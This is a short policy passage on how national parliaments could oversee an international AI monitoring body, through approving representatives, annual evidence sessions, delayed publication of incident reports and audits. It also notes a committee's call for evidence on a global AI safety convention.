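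Parliaments could oversee an international monitoring body more closely by approving their country's representative in advance and requiring that person to give evidence every year. They could also insist that the body publish its incident reports after a fixed delay and let national auditors inspect its work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has begun to involve itself early by publishing a call for evidence on a global AI safety convention before the negotiations had produced a text.
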